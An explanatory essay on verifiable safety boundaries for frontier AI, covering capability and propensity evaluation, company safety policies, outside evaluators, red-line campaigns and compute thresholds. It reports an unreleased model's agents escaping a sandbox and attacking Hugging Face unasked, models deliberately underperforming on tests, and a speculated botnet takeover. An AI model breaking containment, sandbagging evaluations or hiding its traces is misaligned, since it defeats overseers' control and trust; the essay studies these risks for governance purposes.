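# A verifiable safety boundary for AI systems: who checks it, and who is responsible when it is crossed

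## What is a safety boundary for an AI system, and what would it mean to verify one?

A safety boundary for an AI system is a stated limit on what the system may do, or be able to do, without specified safeguards. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can break into well-defended computer networks until it has measures to stop customers from using that ability. The boundary is verifiable if someone other than the company that built the system can determine whether the system has crossed it. A red line is a safety boundary meant to hold without exception, whatever the benefits of crossing it.

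Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many of these models now work as agents. Someone gives them a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and they carry out a long series of steps on their own. An agent that can find and repair flaws in software has much of what it needs to exploit them, so a safety boundary has to deal with abilities that people want for good reasons.

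### Three events with one name

People say an AI system has "crossed the line" when a model gains a listed capability, when a safeguard fails, or when a system does something forbidden. These are different events, and cyberattacks show how much they can differ.

Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can discover unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it could not rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model. The announcement concerned only the model's abilities, and OpenAI had tightened the controls around Astra and paused work that did not meet them.

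A month earlier, a separate, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The incident involved both a forbidden act and the failure of a safeguard, in this case a sandbox (an isolated computing environment for testing). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

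Either event can also happen by itself. Suppose a filter that blocks requests for attack code stops working for a weekend, on a model too weak to write attack code that runs. The safeguard has failed, but the model has gained no ability and harmed no one. Or suppose an office agent, sent to fetch a file, gets into another company's server by trying the password "admin". The agent has done something forbidden, but guessing a default password takes no rare skill, and no control failed if nobody had installed one on outgoing connections.

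Abilities, safeguards and forbidden acts have to be checked in different ways. Testers can look for an ability before it does harm, and they can find a weak safeguard by trying to defeat it. Evidence of a forbidden act is in activity logs and with the victim. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model was below every capability threshold even if the model had broken into someone's server that day.

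### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is something a system can do, and a capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further duties. Establishing a capability is difficult because a system may not show an ability it has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have had poor instructions or the wrong tools, or have deliberately underperformed.

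A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when testers try to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in which changing the elicitation on certain agent tasks made much more difference than changing the model version. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

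A propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show why the two need different mathematics. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much and too little can both do damage, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

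P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the ends of an acceptable band, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500, while a timid one takes the certain $10.

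Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of language models. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and predictions improved when they used capability and propensity together. They chose mild tendencies, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the method but provides little evidence about hacking. They also shifted the models' tendencies deliberately. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes doing this with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. If instructions can shift a tendency, a measurement made in the developer's laboratory may not hold once another company writes its own system prompt.

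A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a capability, such as refusals, access limits, monitoring or isolation. A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is both a safeguard and a propensity, so the two categories overlap. OpenAI treats alignment, roughly a model's disposition to act as its developers intend, as one of its protections. During training, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it trusts that disposition less then.

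### What each kind of check can answer

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. Checking a safety boundary usually takes both, because someone must measure the model and someone must confirm that the developer's account of its tests and safeguards is accurate.

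| Term | Question it answers | In the cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the system do, what does it tend to do, or how well does a safeguard hold? | Testers set the model loose on defended practice networks and count the break-ins |
| Audit | Did the company do what a stated standard or its own policy requires? | An auditor checks whether the company ran those tests before release and acted on them |
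| Certification | Will an authorised body formally state that the product or process meets a standard? | A licensed body signs a certificate for the model's access controls |
| Safety case | Why should anyone believe that the system is safe enough for this use? | The developer argues from test results, isolation and monitoring that a serious attack is very unlikely |

A company can pass an audit against its own policy and still have a dangerous product, because the policy may demand too little. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year. That review would cover only procedural compliance, not "substantive outcomes". Certification similarly depends on what its standard requires.

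A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its strength depends on the kind of argument it makes. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, observed that developers were in effect relying on an "inability argument", which holds that models are safe because they are not yet good enough to do the dangerous thing. That argument stops holding as models improve. Painter, METR's policy director, expected developers to need arguments based on monitoring, internal controls and alignment instead, and thought these would take a lot of work. OpenAI now uses safety cases, but in September 2026 it still called them an aspiration and admitted that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training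 AI models safer*. One reason, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), is that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, while a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment has no such bounded list of failures.

Verification also comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, an auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, while at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

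### Who is involved, and who holds the evidence

The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation. One company often does both. The user gives the system its tasks. A verifier is any person or body other than the developer that checks a safety claim. One proposed kind is the independent verification organisation, a private verifier that a government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A regulator writes or enforces public rules. An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses and must decide what to charge. This is hard enough with AI that some insurers exclude it. The injured third party, such as the owner of a server that an agent attacks, may never have dealt with any of them.

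The law can assign the cost of an injury in several ways. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took care. A safe harbour shields a company from some liability if it met a stated standard, so who checks the standard can affect how much the company pays.

Nearly everyone on this list depends on the developer for facts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a developer can report before a model is finished: the expected amount of computation, the training data and any protection against poisoned data, the expected level of capability, and whether that level will approach a risk threshold. A customer cannot determine these from the finished product. Developers also run some models only inside the company and give certain customers versions with fewer restrictions,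 so tests of the public product can miss the system that matters most. Brundage and colleagues point out that even published test results rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon could help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have confidential access and do not think publication alone can solve the problem. A developer that has the evidence may still misjudge it. Its staff may not foresee risks outside the company, and they work under pressure to release the model.

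### Frontier safety policies

Developers set most of the boundaries in use today, in documents called frontier safety policies. Painter says the core question is which abilities could appear in a developer's models that the developer would be unprepared to handle safely today. METR formulated the idea for these policies with outside advisers in early 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September.

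The policies use "if-then" commitments. In Painter's example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer needs strong assurance that the model will refuse such requests. The developer also needs enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could train the refusals away. A developer that cannot provide these protections stops advancing the model's capabilities until it can. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, where it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" level, where it could open new routes, it requires them during development as well.

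One attraction of the form is that people can agree on it while disagreeing about how fast AI will advance. Someone who thinks that dangerous abilities are decades away gives up nothing, since the "if" will not come true. The weakness is that somebody has to notice when it does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies, and the counts are lopsided:

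| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for the model's full capability | 7 |

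Every company promises to take some action if a model meets a certain condition, but fewer define that condition, and fewer still commit to the thorough elicitation that would detect it. Two companies, Magic and xAI, set thresholds without committing to such elicitation. The thresholds also differ in what they measure. OpenAI's cyber levels concern capability. xAI accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, which tests a safeguard, and if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, which measures a propensity.

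The company also interprets these boundaries and can change them. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, the company's leadership makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. The Free Press Journal reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy as its models approached or crossed the policy's thresholds. A rewrite at that point may reflect better knowledge or a wish for looser limits, and outsiders have little evidence to tell which. Painter adds that the original proposal had an escape clause. A developer that believed the risk from others' systems was already intolerable could continue past its own threshold if it alerted the authorities and argued for state intervention. Most of these thresholds are conditional, so a developer may pass them once its safeguards are ready, even though people often call them red lines.

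At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more joined later. As a few companies already did, the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. In a parallel statement, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The company pledges were voluntary, and in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed six signatories with no safety framework,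 including Mistral AI and Zhipu, although these were due by a summit in early 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still define the thresholds.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) includes the requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The companies are to make this assessment themselves, consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

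A usable boundary must define what is measured, who measures it, and what follows from the result. In August 2026, OpenAI measured Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws in defended systems, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. It imposed tighter controls while its own verdict was still "cannot rule out". Because tests are so uncertain, developers will often have to act on a verdict like that, so the boundary must include a rule, set in advance, for what happens when nobody can tell which side the model is on.

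## Why want a boundary that outsiders can check, and why might it be a mistake?

Developers already set their own limits, so anyone who wants outsiders to check those limits has to explain why the companies' own checks are not enough. Two campaigns have recently tried to make that case, and they ask for different things.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil-society groups, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The organisers endorse no particular list, but their examples include giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons (a use)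 and building a system that can replicate itself without human authorisation (a behaviour). An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. AI systems have increasingly helped to build their own successors since about the summer of 2026, and he fears that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

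Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each frontier company with an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

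Neither campaign sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but both rely on something like this:

1. Some AI capabilities could cause harm that nobody can repair afterwards.
2. Developers that compete with one another will not reliably restrain themselves.
3. A limit fixed in advance binds a developer better than a judgement made at the time.
4. People outside the company can tell whether a system is within the limit.
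5. Checking costs less than the harm it prevents.

Most of the arguments for and against a boundary that outsiders can check rest on empirical claims. What developers have done when a limit became inconvenient is evidence of whether they restrain themselves. Researchers can test whether outsiders can detect a crossing by giving them systems with known abilities and counting what they miss. The claim about irreparable harm is also empirical, but nobody wants to wait for such harm to happen, so the evidence has to come from smaller incidents and from tests of what models can do. The case for setting limits in advance depends partly on how organisations behave and partly on how much flexibility is worth giving up. Weighing the losses on each side requires estimates of both and a judgement about whose losses matter most, which measurement can't provide.

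### Harm that nobody can repair

People usually learn to make a technology safe by having accidents and fixing what caused them. That works only if they can recover from the first accident. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, fears that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". The organisers say the main purpose of red lines is to prevent severe and potentially irreversible harm, and they list engineered pandemics among the dangers.

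Amodei's botnet is a weaker example of irreparable harm. A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars is very large, but companies can rebuild their networks and governments can compensate victims. An engineered pandemic fits the premise more closely because deaths cannot be reversed.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will produce sudden disasters of this kind. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to world-changing technologies like electricity and the internet rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says he expects the effects of more capable models, good or bad, to take decades because so many bottlenecks stand in the way. If he is right, trouble will first appear on a small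 scale and people will have time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor think recent events support them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), a response to the Hugging Face break-in published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the public learned about "rogue" agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They also concede that they had underestimated how quickly AI abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

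Those concessions weaken the argument from bottlenecks. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but that does not delay an agent that attacks another company from inside its developer's own test. The evidence from incidents is also incomplete, because agents that leave obvious traces are the most likely to be discovered. People would see a run of clumsy agents whether or not more skilful ones had escaped notice. The incidents show that warnings can come early, so there is good reason to look for them, but they do not prove that a warning will always come.

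### Companies in a race

In January 2026, Amodei described the money in AI as a trap, writing that the prize is so glittering that "it is very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies similarly describe intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support tools for slowing the whole frontier together, if that becomes necessary.

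How much an outside check could help with this depends on what the companies want. Suppose two developers would each prefer that both take an extra six months over safety, but neither will wait while the other pushes ahead. Verification might be enough for them, because each only needs to know that the other has slowed. If instead each would prefer to race while its rival waits, an evaluator could only report the cheating, and the arrangement would also need penalties. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart from public statements, since a company that planned to cheat would also say that it wanted everyone to slow down.

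Amodei also argues the other side, that competition can improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. There is some public evidence of companies copying one another. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too.

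A race to the top works only if employees and customers can tell which company is behaving better, and for that they need information that the companies have not selected. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2026), also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. He considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low. If he is right, a rival that matched it would still be dangerous. Amodei does not claim that the race to the top is sufficient, and in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

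Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Amodei about much else, have moved closer to his view on this question. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Companies have also revised their own pledges as their models approached the limits. Companies therefore seem unreliable at restraining themselves, but this doesn't settle whether an outside verifier is a better remedy than legal liability. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to prevent one even without inspections, but liability is a weaker deterrent if the damage would exceed the company's assets.

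### Limits fixed in advance

The case for fixing a limit early is that a company makes worse decisions once it has a finished model. By then it has spent the money, its rivals may be about to release something similar, and an ambiguous test result is easy to read favourably. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a rule for such moments, under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failure triggers a pause. The rule applies "whenever, and each time" a model fails, so the company cannot dismiss a particular failure as unimportant.

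Amodei's position is less strict. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. A promise to stop after a change of mind relies on the kind of judgement that advance limits exist to replace, and it leaves the decision with the people who would lose most by stopping. Amodei's proposals for legislation are firmer and include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

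AI researchers disagree about whether fixed limits are wise. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews were about AI systems that automate AI research, which 20 of the 25 identified as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

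The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". Although this is looser than a prohibition without exceptions, participants still disagreed over whether it was good policy. One former employee of a frontier company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". People on both sides of the disagreement named three practical problems. A threshold precise enough to measure may no longer correspond to the danger. Verification and enforcement would be difficult, and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The timing is also hard to get right.

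According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. Only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, however, and it is possible to want both. Participants suggested measures such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research, and more visibility into models that it uses only internally. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the most advanced systems for internal use. Outsiders would have to check the mandatory reports too, so a researcher can reject red lines and still need something like Amodei's evaluators.

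These interviews show the range of expert opinion better than they show how common each view is. The researchers recruited ten participants through their own contacts and referrals, and one author alone developed the categories for the answers.

One participant, formerly of a frontier company, thought that drawing a line too early could handicap beneficial development, while drawing it too late would make it useless. Another, still at a frontier company, expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. Amodei's view of the pause proposed in 2023 gives this worry some support. He thinks it made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks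 current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

A limit can bind a company without being permanent. A legislature could fix a threshold for two years and require a public body to review it then, so that a developer could not relax it in the week before a release. The review would allow for mistakes about timing, but it would need people who understood the newest models, and most such people work for the developers.

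### What an outsider can measure

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point to arms control as proof that states can verify an agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. This example is encouraging about diplomacy but less so about measurement, because inspectors can weigh a chemical, while an AI model's ability to write malicious software may go unnoticed until someone prompts it in the right way.

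The first difficulty, the specification problem, is how to word the limit. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk that people worry about. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Most people can see the fear behind this rule, but an inspector could not apply it as written. Programmers already use automatic tools to make software run faster, including the software that trains AI, and it is unclear whether this counts as AI improving itself.

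Suppose the drafters replace the phrase with a score of 80% on a set of research-engineering tasks. Outsiders with access to the model can then check the limit by running the test, but the score is less closely tied than the phrase to what the drafters wanted to prevent. A model that scores 85% might still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment, while one that scores 70% might double the speed of a company's research if a few engineers correct its mistakes. The developer might also train the model in ways that lower its score without making it less useful.

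Many useful laws rely on crude measures that outsiders can check. A legal limit on blood alcohol is a crude measure of dangerous driving, since some people drive badly below it. But alcohol affects driving in much the same way from year to year, while the relation between a test score and the danger from an AI system can change with each new model or set of tools. A regulator could use several measures together and treat a high score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of danger. Errors in the threshold would then do less harm, but the regulator would need some of the judgement that the fixed limit was supposed to remove.

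Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, which would remain even if the wording were perfect. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), they argue that whether a model is safe usually depends on where and how people use it. For example, an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and asking her to open an attachment may be an ordinary message or the start of a cyberattack, depending on the attachment. The model that wrote the email never sees the attachment. To guarantee that the model would never write a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

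Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering. Disinformation does not require false statements, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners that can inspect attachments.

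The argument has limits, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor state themselves. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model's refusal to produce them is valuable in every setting. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. The Hugging Face break-in involved no malicious customer hiding his purpose. OpenAI had designed the test and chosen its controls, so it had the context that is missing in the phishing case. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

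Narayanan and Kapoor want independent testers to look for early signs of what attackers could do with new models, partly because developers have a reason not to look too hard. A company that builds the most powerful hacking system it can around its own model may find a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to withhold the model or admit that it is releasing something dangerous. So their argument is against certifying a model as safe in general, and does not rule out a narrower finding, such as that a model with certain tools and controls could not break into certain kinds of network.

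Governments that host no frontier developer have mostly regulated how AI is used. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Rules about use can take account of context, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but enforcement has to wait for harm, as Schwab and colleagues point out. Waiting is acceptable for a phishing campaign, but it is no use when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

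Amodei's evaluators would avoid part of the measurement problem by checking what companies do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. An evaluator can confirm that engineers ran a promised test without determining everything the model can do. Access is already a problem, though; according to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee can see, to protect their intellectual property. Testing also still has limits, and evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its outlook.

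### What the checks would cost

Checking is worth its cost, in purely financial terms, if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × H,

where C is the yearly cost of the checks, including delays to useful products, H is the size of the harm, and p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of that harm without and with the checks. Take $200 billion for H, at the low end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions". A system of checks that cost $1 billion a year would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by half a percentage point. For a pandemic that killed millions of people, a much smaller reduction would do.

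Nobody knows the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), complain that such estimates use "pseudo-quantification" to make speculation look rigorous. This is a serious objection to multiplying a guessed chance of human extinction by the value of the whole future, since almost any burden would then look justified. The objection is weaker against a case based on cyberattacks, where investigators can study real incidents and measure how often models succeed at particular steps. These estimates would still be rough, but they could show whether a half-point reduction was plausible.

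The formula also allows for checks that make matters worse. If a hospital relies on a certificate and connects an agent to its network without taking its own precautions, p₁ may be higher than p₀, and the checks would then do harm even if they cost nothing. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023) raised a related concern after the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. It described the debate there as increasingly like "safety washing", with world leaders lending legitimacy to an agenda built on faulty assumptions. Mowshowitz doubts that any law could specify Amodei's proposed risk assessments in a way that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already maintains one document to satisfy California law and a separate safety policy of its own.

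One protection against false assurance is to limit how much passing the test shields the company. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a developer that obeys AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. The developer would then have a reason to look for dangers that the official test had missed. The hospital would still need to know exactly what the certificate covered.

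Checks may also help the largest companies, because an evaluation takes up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), reports that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", and that others read his essay as marketing before a sale of shares. Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a possible public offering. This is a reason to examine Amodei's proposals carefully, but they could benefit Anthropic and still be good rules.

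Lawmakers can reduce the burden by applying the checks only to the most capable models, as most current proposals would. Small developers would then pay nothing until they approached the frontier, when they would begin to threaten established companies. Once mandatory checks begin, researchers could look at whether this arrangement protects those companies in practice by counting how many new developers reach the frontier and how many stop just short of it.

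Some of the harm that critics care about most comes from systems that would never come near a frontier threshold, because they need no exceptional abilities. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* describes algorithms that claim to predict crime but simply send police to nonwhite neighbourhoods, and others that falsely accuse migrants of welfare fraud. Testing whether a new model can design a virus does not help a family that has wrongly lost its benefits, and governments have a limited number of technically trained staff to assign to either problem.

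The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does include civil rights in its examples of forbidden uses, which cover mass surveillance and social scoring. All 193 member states of UNESCO have already agreed to oppose both practices. But the six dangers that the organisers say came up at every workshop are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children, and do not include surveillance or discrimination. A red line on uses could cover both, but checking it would mean inspecting the police forces and welfare offices that run the systems, and an evaluator stationed at Anthropic would have no contact with them.

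## Where can the boundary be drawn?

A safety boundary can be based on the computation used to train a model, the model's tested abilities, its estimated risk, its conduct, or the harm it has caused. A regulator can know the amount of computation before training begins but can measure harm only after it has occurred. A boundary based on a later measurement rests on better evidence of danger but leaves less time to act.

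The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would regulate the largest American AI developers, relies on all five at different points. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The definitions in the July text may therefore change.

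### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For language models, engineers often estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer can do this sum before it switches on a chip, so no other measure gives an earlier warning. Compute is also the easiest of the five to check, because an auditor can compare the developer's figure with its records of chips, running time and electricity.

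The FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties.

Compute measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. A developer could build a dangerous model below the threshold by using efficient methods or by training a small model to imitate a large one. Better tools can also make a finished model more dangerous without adding to its training compute. But an inefficient developer could spend 10²⁶ operations on a mediocre model and take on all the duties.

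The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to review its compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of progress in hardware and algorithms, but lets the official only "increase" it. As chips get cheaper, more developers with unremarkable models will pass 10²⁶ operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in four years.

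Some lawmakers prefer to draw the boundary by cost and revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The revenue test exempts universities and start-ups, but it also excludes new models, which have no revenue from the previous year, so the boundary no longer gives early warning.

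### Measured capability

Capability thresholds are closer to the danger. METR collected the companies' wording in December 2025, and on biological, chemical and similar weapons the levels differ more than their names suggest:

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background in creating a known threat | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one with laboratory equipment and no human help |
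| Anthropic | "CBRN-3": significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons | "CBRN-4": substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme |
| Microsoft | "High": gives meaningful help to someone with a science education on a known threat, or to an expert on a new one | "Critical": gives meaningful help to an expert on a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

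All three lower levels cover a model that helps a science graduate make a known weapon. But if a model let a complete beginner make one, Microsoft would rate it "Critical" and OpenAI only "High". In 2026 Anthropic moved to levels called CB-1 and CB-2, which separate known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones.

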